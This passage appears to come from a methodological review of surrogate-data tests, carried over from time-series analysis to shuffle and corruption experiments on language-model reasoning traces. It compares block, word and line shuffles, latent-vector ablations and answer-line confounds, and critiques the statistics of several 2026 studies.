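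Their analysis of an electrical recording of a patient's brain during an epileptic seizure was harder to interpret. A nonlinear prediction method made smaller errors on the recording than on any of 99 surrogates, so the test rejected the null at the 1% level. But the errors were still more than half the typical size of the signal, which made chaos in the strict sense unlikely. The test couldn't identify what kind of nonlinearity was present.

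A failure to reject the null hypothesis is also hard to interpret. Schreiber and Schmitz could not distinguish 1,560 monthly values of a Pacific climate index from 99 surrogates. They thought it most likely that the climate is nonlinear but that a single monthly series captures too little of it for the test to detect the nonlinearity.

### Constrained realisations

A researcher can also make surrogates by fitting a model to the data and running it repeatedly. Theiler and Prichard (1996), in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing*, call these surrogates typical realisations and contrast them with constrained realisations, which match chosen features of the data exactly and are otherwise random. Shuffling the data gives a constrained realisation, while drawing N values from it with replacement gives a typical one, because some values will repeat and others will not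 appear.

The distinction matters when the test statistic depends on a feature that the null hypothesis does not specify. Suppose the null is that the data are Gaussian with an unknown mean and variance, and the statistic is the average fourth power of the values, which depends heavily on the variance. If a sample happens to have a large variance, the fitted model will too, and the surrogates' statistics will cluster around the data's own value. In Theiler and Prichard's simulations, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% almost never rejected a true null, and it missed many real departures from the null. When they rescaled every surrogate to have exactly the mean and variance of the data, the false-positive rate rose to about 5% and the test detected far more of the real departures.

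They warn against using constrained surrogates to put error bars on an estimate. The surrogates can vary much less than repetitions of the experiment would, because the constraints remove some of the natural variation.

Fourier methods can impose only a few kinds of constraint. Schreiber (1998), in *Constrained randomization of time series data*, gave a more general method that starts from a random shuffle of the data and defines a penalty that is zero when the surrogate satisfies every constraint. It repeatedly tries swapping two values, accepting any swap that lowers the penalty and, at first, some that raise it, to avoid getting stuck in a poor arrangement. This procedure, called simulated annealing, can preserve even slow changes in the mean and variance. In their review, Schreiber and Schmitz used it on 1,500 daily returns of a German bond future whose volatility changed over time. They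 found no difference between the data and 19 surrogates with the same changing volatility.

However, greater flexibility makes the null hypothesis harder to state. Preserving the power spectrum corresponds to a known class of processes, but an arbitrary list of constraints usually doesn't. The null hypothesis is then only that the listed features account for the result. Tests on reasoning traces nearly always have this kind of null hypothesis, because nobody has a simple process that generates a plausible trace.

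### Four baselines for one set of brain recordings

*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) compared four baselines on the same brain recordings, from 121 people who had each listened to a story lasting about 15 minutes. A linear decoder used the electrical activity to reconstruct features of the speech, including the envelope, which follows its loudness. The researchers then correlated each reconstruction with the real feature.

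The raw correlations were misleading. One of the highest was for a version of the envelope filtered to a very narrow band of frequencies. This version carries hardly any information about the speech, but it is easy to reconstruct because it is close to a single regular wave. The researchers therefore used four methods to estimate how large a correlation would arise in five-second windows of the envelope if the brain activity had nothing to do with the speech.

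Random shuffling gave by far the narrowest range of chance correlations, centered around zero. The envelope and the reconstruction both change slowly, so they can rise and fall together for a while by accident, which produces a sizeable correlation. Shuffling makes the envelope jump rapidly, so this can no longer happen. Geirnaert and colleagues therefore judged the shuffle too liberal, because it would class too many correlations as significant.

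The error can be severe. Suppose two long series are unrelated, and values k steps apart within each series have a correlation of 0.9^k. The standard deviation of the chance correlation between the two series is about √(1 + 2 Σ 0.81^k) = 3.1 times as large as it is after one series is shuffled, where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A researcher who took a two-sided 5% threshold from the shuffles would wrongly report a relationship about 53% of the time.

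Circular shifting moves the envelope in time by a random amount and wraps the end round to the beginning. This preserves the spectrum exactly, but a small shift leaves the envelope almost aligned with the brain activity. The baseline therefore had a second bump at high correlations, and its average was above the zero expected when there is no relationship. Shifts would have to be about 2.5 seconds apart to count as independent, so 100 of them would need more than four minutes of data.

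Phase scrambling avoided this problem and produced a broad, smooth baseline. But it destroys the sharp onsets of natural speech and holds the spectrum fixed, although the spectrum would differ between passages.

The researchers preferred misalignment, which compares the reconstruction with the real envelope of a different part of the story. Every surrogate is then real speech, with natural onsets and variation. The method needs a long recording and assumes that different parts of the story are statistically alike.

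Geirnaert and colleagues had no independently known baseline to check the four methods against, so they support their preference for misalignment by argument. They argue that each method tests a different null hypothesis, and that misalignment tests the one they care about, that the brain activity is no more closely related to this speech than to any other.

### From measurements to words

Each of these surrogates has an approximate counterpart for a reasoning trace. Word counts correspond to the distribution of values, and short-range word order corresponds to autocorrelation.

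| Time-series surrogate | What it keeps | Counterpart for a trace | What the counterpart keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | Every value | Words in random order | Word counts |
| Phase randomisation | Autocorrelation | Shuffle that preserves adjacent pairs of words | Word counts and short-range order |
| Shuffle within segments | Values and slow trends | Words shuffled within each part of the trace | Word counts and rough position |
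| Circular shift | Spectrum, and order except at the join | Trace cut between two sentences, with the parts exchanged | Sentences, and their order except at the join |
| Misaligned segment | Natural structure of a real recording | Real trace from another question | Fluency and the form of an argument |

Bad surrogates cause trouble for different reasons in the two kinds of test, though. In a time-series test, the data are a random draw from an unknown process, and the surrogates must be as probable as the data if the null is true. A flat spectrum or a jump at the ends breaks this condition and produces false positives. A trace test requires only that the answers be exchangeable. A badly made surrogate there leads to a wrong explanation instead. For example, a program meant to preserve adjacent pairs of words might break some of them by accident. The test could then correctly reject invariance,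 but the researcher could wrongly attribute the result to the order of the argument instead of the broken pairs.

Schreiber and Schmitz recommend comparing the surrogates with the data on a simple linear statistic before running the real test. For text, a researcher can compare the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Many models use different tokens for a word depending on whether it begins with a space or a capital letter, so a shuffle that preserves every word can still change the number of tokens in the trace.

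Traces are also non-stationary, since they tend to restate the problem at the beginning and give a result at the end. Shuffling all the words or sentences mixes these parts, so the answers may change because the result has moved, even if the model ignores the order of the steps. A test could then wrongly conclude that step order matters, just as a test on a time series can mistake non-stationarity for nonlinear dynamics.

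Researchers have developed several surrogates for non-stationary series. According to *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011), one approach divides the series into stationary segments, makes a surrogate of each and joins the surrogates together. The small-shuffle method moves values only a short distance, which preserves long trends. A researcher could apply similar methods to a trace by shuffling words within each sentence, or by moving each sentence at most two places.

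### Why random phases don't work on words

Phase randomisation itself doesn't carry over to text, because it needs quantities that can be added and averaged. Each token has an identification number, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, so token 5,000 might be "train" and token 5,001 "purple". A Fourier surrogate could contain the value 5,000.6, which isn't a token, and rounding it to 5,001 would insert an unrelated word.

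Giving each word its own series, with 1 wherever it occurs and 0 elsewhere, doesn't solve the problem. The first word of a four-word text, if it isn't repeated, has the series 1, 0, 0, 0. Randomizing the phases could turn this into 0.85, −0.35, 0.15, 0.35. The spectrum is unchanged, but a word can't occur −0.35 times at a position. Rank ordering could turn the numbers back into a 1 and three 0s, but if this were done separately for each word, two words might be assigned to the same position and none to another.

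Schreiber's annealing method works on text because it only swaps items already in the sequence. For text, it could minimize the change in how often each pair of words occurs within five words of each other.

Some models carry out their intermediate reasoning steps as vectors, which are lists of numbers that can be added and averaged. In this approach, called latent reasoning, the model feeds the vectors back into itself without converting them to words. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested whether two methods for training such models, COCONUT and CODI, produce vectors that affect the answer. They replaced all of a model's reasoning vectors with zeros, with the average vector for each position, or with norm-matched noise, meaning random vectors of the same magnitude as the originals.

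The choice of replacement sometimes determined the result. After CODI training, a one-billion-parameter Llama model changed 0.39% of its answers to a set of logic puzzles when average vectors replaced its reasoning, 1.40% with norm-matched noise, and 36.91% with zeros. An all-zero vector has no length, so it may disturb the model whatever the original vectors contained. A researcher who had used only zeros might have mistaken this disturbance for evidence that the vectors' content mattered a great deal.

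Norm-matched noise keeps each vector's length but destroys its direction and any relationship between successive vectors. Phase randomisation would preserve some of that relationship. The researcher would treat each coordinate's values across the reasoning steps as a short time series and randomise its phases. Using the same random phases for every coordinate would also preserve the correlations between coordinates, as Schreiber and Schmitz explain for recordings with several channels. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this.

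It would have drawbacks. The surrogates would come from a small family, because CODI uses six reasoning vectors and a series of six values has only two phases that can vary freely, plus one wave whose sign can be reversed. The Fourier transform would also treat the last reasoning step as leading back to the first. The lengths of the individual vectors would change, and adjusting them afterwards would alter the spectrum, so an iterative method might again be necessary.

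### Shuffles that preserve adjacent pairs

The closest textual equivalent of preserving autocorrelation comes from biology. To test whether a long stretch shared by two DNA sequences could be a coincidence, biologists compare the match with matches between shuffled sequences. *Modelling Is More Versatile Than Shuffling* points out that a plain shuffle assumes each letter is independent of the ones before it. Real DNA breaks this assumption. For example, the pair TA is rarer than the frequencies of T and A would suggest.

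Stephen Altschul and Bruce Erickson published a shuffle in 1985 that preserves how many times each pair of adjacent letters occurs. It represents the sequence as a graph, with a point for each distinct letter and an arrow for each adjacent pair. For example, the sequence A B A C A has the arrows A→B, B→A, A→C and C→A. Any route that starts at A and uses every arrow exactly once spells out a sequence with the same letters and pairs. B and C have only one exit each, so the only choice is whether to go from the first A to B or to C. Going to C first gives A C A B A, the only alternative to the original.

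Starting at A matters here because the sequence begins and ends with the same letter. B A C A B has the same four pairs, but it has two As instead of three and two Bs instead of one. In *Shuffling Biological Sequences*, Kandel, Matias and colleagues show that fixing the starting letter excludes such sequences. They also give a faster way to choose uniformly among all valid routes, and extend the method to runs of three or more letters.

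With words in place of letters, the method can produce surrogates that read naturally but say something different. Consider this invented piece of a trace, with each full stop counted as a word:

the train covers 60 km . the bus covers 40 km .

Swapping "train" and "bus" leaves every pair count unchanged, because both words stand between "the" and "covers". The new text is as fluent as the old one, but it gives each vehicle the wrong distance. Swapping the two sentences also preserves every pair count, but it leaves the facts the same. Even for a text this short, the surrogates therefore mix harmful changes with harmless ones, so their average effect will understate how much the model depends on the facts. To test the facts alone, a researcher has to choose the edits by meaning.

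### Tighter constraints and lower power

Constraints quickly reduce the number of available surrogates. The same twelve-word text has 29,937,600 distinct arrangements if only the word counts have to stay the same. Preserving adjacent pairs leaves four, including the original. If runs of three words must be preserved, "train covers 60" ties the train to its distance and ". the bus" fixes which sentence comes second, so only the original remains and no test is possible.

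A test usually loses power, the probability of detecting a real effect, before it runs out of surrogates. Schreiber and Schmitz note that surrogates too similar to the data don't make a test invalid, but can greatly reduce its power. For example, the sequence A B A C A has 20 arrangements, but only two preserve its adjacent pairs. With only those two, an ordinary permutation test whose statistic depends only on the sequence could never give a p-value below 1/2.

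A trace test avoids this floor because the model can answer several times from the same text. But if the researcher draws the two pair-preserving arrangements with equal probability, half of the surrogates will be the original. Suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time with the original and 50% of the time with the alternative. The surrogates' average is then 70%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. Detecting the smaller gap at the 5% level with 80% power takes roughly 59 answers per condition instead of 17. Leaving the original out of the draws restores the full gap, and the test remains valid because that choice doesn't depend on the answers. But the comparison then uses only one alternative text, and any peculiarity of that text could explain the result.

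Longer traces usually have more surrogates, but the number depends on how often words repeat. A word that occurs only once, and not at the start or end of the trace, keeps the same two neighbours in every pair-preserving shuffle, so a run of such words moves as a block. If most of the numbers and names in a calculation occur once, the shuffle may leave many of its steps intact and change only their order.

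## Shuffled traces

Most researchers who shuffle reasoning traces cut the trace into pieces, put the pieces in random order, and ask the model for its answer, which is simpler than the pair-preserving method. Shuffling preserves the order within each piece, so each piece size, or grain, tests a different invariance null.

| Pieces that move | What the surrogate keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
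| Tokens | Word fragments and their counts | Many whole words and numbers, and all order |
| Words | Every word and number, and its count | Phrases, sentences, and which words belong together |
| Blocks of n words | Word counts and about (n − 1)/n of adjacent pairs | Longer phrases and the order of the blocks |
| Words within each line | Which words share a line, and the order of the lines | Word order inside each line |
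| Lines or sentences | Every statement, word for word | The order of the steps, what "this" refers to, and which step comes last |

Shuffling a trace's tokens can create new numbers as well as change the order of the text. If the tokens for 70 and 21 have no spaces attached and land side by side, the model reads 7021.

Any reordering of a trace's lines is also a reordering of its words. A test that rejects invariance to line order therefore also rejects invariance to word order, but the converse does not hold. Comparing shuffles at different grains is often more informative than any single test. For example, if accuracy falls when words move anywhere in the trace but not when they move only within their own line, scrambled word order can't be the whole explanation.

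### Shuffling blocks of words

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, systematically varied how finely they shuffled the traces. One model writes a trace for a multiple-choice question, and the experimenters delete any sentence that declares the answer. A reader model then receives the question and the trace, presented as its own earlier reply, and must respond with a single letter. Its score depends only on the probabilities it gives to the option letters as its first token. The reader therefore can't reason further, and the test isolates how it gets an answer from the trace.

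Qwen2.5-14B, the stronger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and GPT-4o-mini each read their own traces in a separate setup. In the fourth setup, Qwen2.5-14B read traces from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options), LogiQA (logic) and MedQA (medical licensing). Each condition pooled three samples of 500 questions.

Wang and Wei's main results come from the fourth setup, where the trace helps most. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B answered 50.9% of questions correctly with no trace and 83.9% with the full trace. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only to 83.1%. Shuffling all the words lowered it to 66.5%, which is still 15.6 points above no trace, or 47% of the trace's benefit. Shuffling two-word blocks lowered it to 76.5%.

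One example gives P(A) = 0.8, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A ∪ B) = 0.9 and asks for P(A ∩ B). The reader model answers correctly when given the full trace or the trace with its sentences shuffled, but incorrectly when given no trace or the trace with its words shuffled. Shuffling the sentences leaves "P(A ∩ B) = 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4" intact, so the model can still read the final calculation and its result.

To compare block sizes, Wang and Wei define a gap-recovery statistic:

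GR(n) = [Acc(n) − Acc(words shuffled)] / [Acc(full trace) − Acc(words shuffled)],

where Acc(n) is the accuracy with blocks of n words. A value of 0 means that the blocks help no more than loose words do, and 1 means that they help as much as the full trace. For two-word blocks in the main setup, GR(2) = (76.5 − 66.5) / (83.9 − 66.5) = 0.57. In their table of block sizes, Wang and Wei appear to set the sentence shuffle to 1 instead of the full trace, which makes little difference here because the two accuracies are so close. The table gives 0.56 for two-word blocks and 0.72 for three-word blocks.

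The statistic leaves out whatever the loose words contribute. Measured from the no-trace accuracy instead, two-word blocks keep 78% of the trace's benefit.

GR is also unstable when the gap is small. A one-point error in Acc(n) changes GR by about 0.06 when the gap is 17 points, but by 0.25 when the gap is 4 points. For GPT-4o-mini on LogiQA, the GR values for blocks of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 words are 0.45, 0.26, 0.43, 0.71, 0.87 and 1.48. The dip at three words and the final 1.48 seem more likely to come from noise than from how the model reads.

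Wang and Wei call the smallest n with GR(n) above 0.5 the critical window. Across the twelve combinations of setup and dataset in their table, it is two or three words in eight combinations, five words in three (they did not test four words), and eight words for GPT-4o-mini on LogiQA.

They call the rise from loose words to short blocks strikingly steep, and conclude that the trace helps mainly through its vocabulary and through words that occur close together, rather than through the derivation as a whole. The rise looks steep partly because it is measured in block sizes. Two-word blocks preserve half of all adjacent pairs, and blocks of three, five and eight preserve 67%, 80% and 88%. In the main setup on MMLU-Pro, the recovered shares for the same block sizes are 0.56, 0.72, 0.85 and 0.98. Accuracy therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of intact pairs, with no sharp threshold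 at two words.

When Qwen2.5-14B reads its own traces, the shares of the gap closed are 0.14, 0.35, 0.81 and 0.83 for blocks of two, three, five and eight words. This is closer to what we would expect if the model needed three-word phrases, because those blocks keep 0%, 33%, 60% and 75% of three-word phrases intact. The critical window only marks the point where half of the gap has closed, so we can't tell from it whether closing the other half takes longer phrases or just more intact short ones.

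Three further experiments support the view that grouping related words matters more than grammar. When a language model compressed each sentence of the trace to a phrase of 5 to 15 words, the model reading the trace kept nearly all the benefit on MMLU-Pro and MedQA. Keeping related words close together still helped more than keeping only the vocabulary. The recovery curve had a similar shape in Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, although larger models gained less from the trace and were less affected by shuffled words. The shape was also similar when models wrote out numerical answers to mathematics problems instead of choosing a letter, although the harder problem set, MATH500, required somewhat larger blocks.

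### Shuffling the question instead

Wang and Wei tested whether these models can read any text shuffled in short blocks. They applied the same block shuffle to the question, leaving the answer options alone and supplying no trace. The model needed much larger blocks to recover its accuracy than it did with shuffled traces. They conclude that recovery from very short blocks is distinctive of reasoning text.

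The control rules out a general ability to read text scrambled in two-word blocks, but a question and a trace differ in more than style. A model given a scrambled trace still has the intact question to help it make sense of the fragments, whereas a model given a scrambled question has only the answer options intact. A trace may also restate an important figure several times, while a question usually gives it once, so the difference in results could come from repetition rather than from anything special about reasoning. Shuffling the trace in small blocks with the question removed would help to separate the two explanations.

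### Long traces on mathematics, code and science

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, ran shuffle tests on harder problems with three larger models, each reading its own traces. They used AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers, ten traces each), CodeElo (408 programming answers, which they graded by running the code) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options). After the trace, they added a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is" so that the model would answer immediately. When given no trace, DeepSeek solved none of the AIME problems with this phrase, but solved 46% without it by reasoning afresh.

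The table shows accuracy in per cent for each kind of shuffle. "Both" means shuffling the lines and also the words within each line.

| Benchmark and model | Original | Lines | Words within lines | Both | All words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| AIME, GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 82.1 | 62.2 | 3.3 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 16.3 |
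| CodeElo, OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9 | 46.3 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 12.8 |
| CodeElo, GPT-OSS-120B | 50.3 | 43.4 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 31.1 | 27.5 |
| CodeElo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 47.3 | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| GPQA, OLMo-3.1-32B | 58.1 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 48.0 | 26.8 |
| GPQA, GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 64.7 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 69.7 | 56.1 |

Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that shuffling lines lowers accuracy by less than 0.5 points, and in their introduction they extend this claim to all three models and all three subjects. Their results support the claim on AIME, and for two of the three models on GPQA. But on CodeElo, OLMo fell from 55.91% to 46.31%, a loss of 9.6 points, while GPT-OSS lost 6.9 and DeepSeek 2.5. If we treat the two conditions as independent, the standard error of each difference is about 3.5 points. OLMo's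 loss is therefore unlikely to be chance, GPT-OSS's is borderline, and DeepSeek's could easily be noise.

The AIME results are also less precise than their published standard errors indicate. The calculation assumes that the 300 traces are independent, but they come from only 30 problems.

Some shuffles change a model's score little separately but lower it a lot together. On CodeElo, shuffling the lines of the trace lowered DeepSeek's score by 2.5 points and shuffling the words within each line raised it by 2.2, but doing both lowered it by 16.2. GPT-OSS shows the same pattern on AIME, with losses of 0.4 and 0.7 points separately and 9.3 together. A likely explanation is that the model can work out what a jumbled line meant if the lines are in sequence, and can work out the sequence if the lines are intact. A single shuffle that doesn't lower the score may therefore still remove something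 the model uses but can replace.

The "both" and "all words" conditions each destroy all word order, but only "both" keeps the words of each line together, so comparing them isolates the effect of grouping. Grouping added about 20 points for GPT-OSS on AIME and for DeepSeek on CodeElo, and 7 to 9 points for every model on GPQA. This fits Wang and Wei's finding about nearby words, but OLMo did slightly better on AIME in the "all words" condition.

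### Why arithmetic survives shuffling better than code

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the trace usually contains it, often several times. Shuffling words leaves that number intact and, in many cases, leaves enough context for the model to pick it out from the other numbers. Shuffling tokens breaks up the context and can damage the number itself. The traces also repeat much of the problem. GPT-OSS still scored 91.3% on AIME when Chen and colleagues shuffled the lines and removed the question.

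The visible answer doesn't fully explain why shuffling lines has little effect on accuracy. With every occurrence of the correct answer masked, shuffling the lines lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy only from 73.3% to 71.3%. The words matter more once they are shuffled. Deleting every letter from the original AIME traces, which leaves the digits and symbols, lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by 1.3 points. After a word shuffle, the same deletion lowered it by 24.9 points. The words may help the model distinguish the final result from the other numbers when position no longer does.

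Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested three models of one to three billion parameters on school arithmetic. Shuffling the steps of the trace kept 68% to 87% of its accuracy gain over no trace. When Liu kept the step containing the answer at the end and shuffled the rest, Qwen recovered 99% of the lost accuracy and Llama 93%. Nearly all of the apparent effect of step order therefore came from which step was last. Researchers studying the order of the argument should use surrogates that keep the last step in place.

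Shuffling did much more harm when the answer wasn't a number. On a logical deduction task with lettered options, Qwen kept 44% of the benefit and Llama 21%. Liu notes that this task also differs from arithmetic in its type of reasoning and its chance level, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the answer's format.

When the answer is a program, it may run to dozens of lines, and the trace may contain only drafts and fragments of it. Word order also matters more in code. "left = mid + 1" and "mid = left + 1" are both valid and use the same words but do different things, and the model can't tell from the shuffled words which one the trace contained. One wrong line can also make the whole program fail. If a program has 40 lines and errors are independent, a fall in accuracy per line from 99.9% to 98% lowers the chance of a fully correct program from 96% to 45%.

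Even so, DeepSeek's score on CodeElo did not drop when words were shuffled only within their lines. Many lines of code, such as the opening of a loop, have one conventional word order, so a strong model can often restore them. Shuffling words across the whole trace leaves it far fewer clues to the original order.

### What a small drop leaves open

If shuffling the lines of a trace hardly changes accuracy, the model depends little on their order to read out a correct answer. This result does not show whether the model uses what the lines assert, because shuffling keeps every assertion. Suppose a trace has three lines: the journey is 180 km, the train covers 60 km in an hour, so the journey takes three hours. A careful human reader would give the same answer whatever order the lines came in. We should expect the same from a model that relies on these facts and from one that copies "three"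 and ignores the rest.

*Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) tests a related method, in which a system generates several traces and selects the one with the highest model confidence. Disruptions such as shuffling the sentences left the accuracy of the selected answers largely unchanged, and the paper concludes that confidence doesn't capture the causal links between steps. That may be right about the order of the steps, but confidence could still depend on whether the individual sentences are true.

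Shuffling a trace's words breaks up its sentences but preserves some of their meaning. In a medical question, the words "potassium", "arrhythmia" and "dialysis" narrow down the answer in any order. The model may also be able to rebuild the original sentences. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) trained a model to put scrambled sentences back in order. It succeeded 94.8% of the time on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one arrangement makes sense, and 50.6% of the time on sentences like "Sam beats John", where two do. They then scrambled the inputs of a separate language model, RoBERTa, on seven classification tasks. RoBERTa was more likely to keep its original answer when the order was easy to recover, though the strength of this effect varied by task. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022)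 likewise finds that sensitivity to order depends on the task and on how far the words move.

A model may also register the order of a trace's steps even when shuffling them doesn't change its answer. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gave 16 models chains of simple functions to apply, with the rules listed in different orders. The order didn't affect the correct answer, yet the more accurate models separated the orderings more clearly in their internal activations. The paper shuffled the problem rather than a reasoning trace, but the same could be true of traces.

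Order should matter most when a trace contains a correction. Suppose a model first calculates 72, then writes "wait, I counted one case twice" and arrives at 70. Shuffling the lines can put the 72 last and separate the correction from the mistake. A researcher could test these traces separately. If the model still answered 70 after the shuffle, it would have to be using something other than order to tell the two results apart, such as how often each appears.

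### What a large drop leaves open

Shuffling a trace can lower accuracy by more than the loss of its information would explain. The clearest example is OLMo on CodeElo, which solved 0.25% of the problems with all the trace's words shuffled, 7.64% with no trace, and 14.78% with randomly drawn words in place of the trace. If shuffling only removed information, OLMo should have scored about as well as it did with no trace. Scrambled text in general can't explain the drop, since OLMo scored higher with random words than with no trace. The model may have copied broken pieces of code into its answer, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

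On CodeElo with the words shuffled within each line, a version of OLMo without instruction tuning solved 35.0% of the problems, while the tuned version solved 3.9%. Since a closely related model could still extract a good deal of information from the scrambled text, at least part of the tuned model's collapse probably reflects its reaction to off-distribution input, not a loss of information. Chen and colleagues report that the untuned version tolerates shuffling almost exactly as well as the tuned one, and infer that the tolerance comes from pretraining. The two versions do perform similarly under the line and word shuffles on AIME, but not under this CodeElo shuffle.

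A drop in score can also be reversible. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) found that shuffling the words lowered models' scores on nearly all the tasks in a standard set of language-understanding tests. The researchers then used a second language model to search for the most probable order of the same words, by repeatedly cutting the text and rearranging the pieces. On the reordered text, the drop was small or absent. Most of the information was therefore in the words themselves, but the tested models couldn't use it when the words were shuffled.

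The same repair could serve as a control for traces. A researcher would shuffle the words, have a second model restore a likely order without seeing the question or the original, and test the reader again. If accuracy returned, the first drop would reflect the difficulty of reading scrambled text. If it didn't, either the original order carried information that the words alone could not supply, or the repair was poor. (Training a model on shuffled traces, as in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), answers a different question, because the model can adapt to the disorder.)

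Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, interpret the drop more directly. They treat each line of a trace as a step, shuffle the lines, and compute

F = ℓ(original trace) − average ℓ(shuffled traces),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the original answer. A higher F, they say, indicates that the trace has a stronger causal influence on the answer. They use two shuffles per trace and try to avoid any that stay too close to the original order. Their measure of closeness is Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of lines still in their original order minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. The limit is 0.3. Moving the third of four lines to the front reverses two of the six pairs, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, and they would draw again.

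Yu and colleagues rightly point out that deleting steps or adding errors changes the information in a trace, while shuffling lines keeps the content of each step. But a high F could come from another change the shuffle makes, such as moving the last line. A low F is also ambiguous, because if every line makes sense by itself, the model could rely completely on the trace and still lose nothing when the lines move.

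To support their claim that their score, F, is less sensitive to changes in content, they varied where in the trace they inserted a sentence revealing the answer. F ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 to 0.68 for early answering and 0.36 to 0.54 for added mistakes. F had the narrowest absolute range, but its highest value was 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 2.7 times for early answering and 1.5 times for added mistakes.

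Yu and colleagues also use F as a reward in training, where the ambiguity could matter more. A model could raise its score by writing lines that make no sense without the ones before them, such as "so double that", without making its answer depend any more on the reasoning.

A placebo edit would help here as well. Swapping two lines that don't depend on each other, such as two facts copied from the question, changes the text but leaves the argument intact. Swapping a conclusion with the premise it rests on also disrupts the argument. If both swaps move lines the same distance and leave the last line in place, any extra loss from the second is better evidence that the model follows the argument than the total loss from a random shuffle.

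## The written answer inside the trace

A reasoning trace often ends by stating its answer. If the last sentence is "The answer is 3", the model can repeat the 3 without using anything before it. Suppose the earlier trace about a 180 km train journey at 60 km an hour ends this way. A researcher changes 60 to 90 but leaves the last sentence alone, and the model still answers 3, so the trace looks unfaithful. When a second researcher changes the last sentence instead, the answer changes, which makes the last step look like the most important part of the reasoning. The model may have just copied the final number in both cases.

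Researchers who score written explanations ran into this problem earlier. *REV* (2022) notes that an explanation can predict an answer perfectly by restating it, without giving any reason for it. *REV* therefore scores an explanation by what it adds to a "vacuous" one that only combines the question and the answer. *RORA* (2024) argues that the vacuous explanation already gives the answer away, which leaves a good explanation almost nothing to add.

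An answer written inside the trace mainly confounds tests that feed a finished trace back to the model. When Lanham and colleagues planted a mistake, by contrast, the model wrote the rest of the trace itself, including any answer line.

### Removing the answer line

Garcia measured the confound on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems whose worked solutions end with "The answer is" and a number. Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping operations (such as plus for minus) and adding one to the numbers. The three-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of the problems correctly when given intact solutions. Corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce its accuracy, but corrupting the last third cut it to 21%. On this evidence alone, only the final steps seem to affect the model's answer.

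Garcia then removed the answer line and repeated the test. The loss from corrupting the last third shrank from 0.760 to 0.040, and the largest loss, 0.063, now came from the middle third. Garcia describes this as a comparison on 300 matched problems, but the printed accuracies behind the 0.760 come from a set of 100. The p-value of 0.022 applies only to whether the remaining 0.040 differs from zero. The difference between the two losses is much too large to be chance, but Garcia's headline figure of a 19-fold reduction is imprecise. The 95% interval for the remaining loss is 0.008 to 0.072, so even if the 0.760 were exact, the reduction could be from about 11-fold to 95-fold.

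A seven-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on competition mathematics. Corrupting the last third of the solutions lowered its score by 63 points when they ended with the answer and by 3 points when they did not.

Adding an answer line has the opposite effect. Garcia wrote 60 problems whose traces define the key quantities at the start and do not restate the answer at the end. With these traces unchanged, Qwen 2.5-3B got 17% right. Adding a correct answer line raised its accuracy to 57%. Adding a wrong one lowered it to zero, and the model gave that wrong answer 62% of the time.

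The text that replaces a removed answer line can itself change a model's answers. One placeholder, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", led Qwen 2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. With a more neutral placeholder, the model got 27% right, compared with 61% when it had the answer line. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy without the answer line also varied, from 58% to 96% across Garcia's experiments. A researcher should therefore compare corrupted and uncorrupted traces that have the same placeholder, as Garcia did, and should not draw strong conclusions from the accuracy of either alone.

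### When the answer line contradicts the steps

A more direct test keeps every step correct and replaces only the final answer with a wrong one. The model should then give the right answer if it works from the steps and the wrong one if it copies the written answer. The table shows some of Garcia's results on GSM8K, in per cent.

| Model | Correct line: right answers | Wrong line: right answers | Wrong line: answers that followed it |
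|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97 | 28 | 63 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 85 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96 | 94 | 1 |

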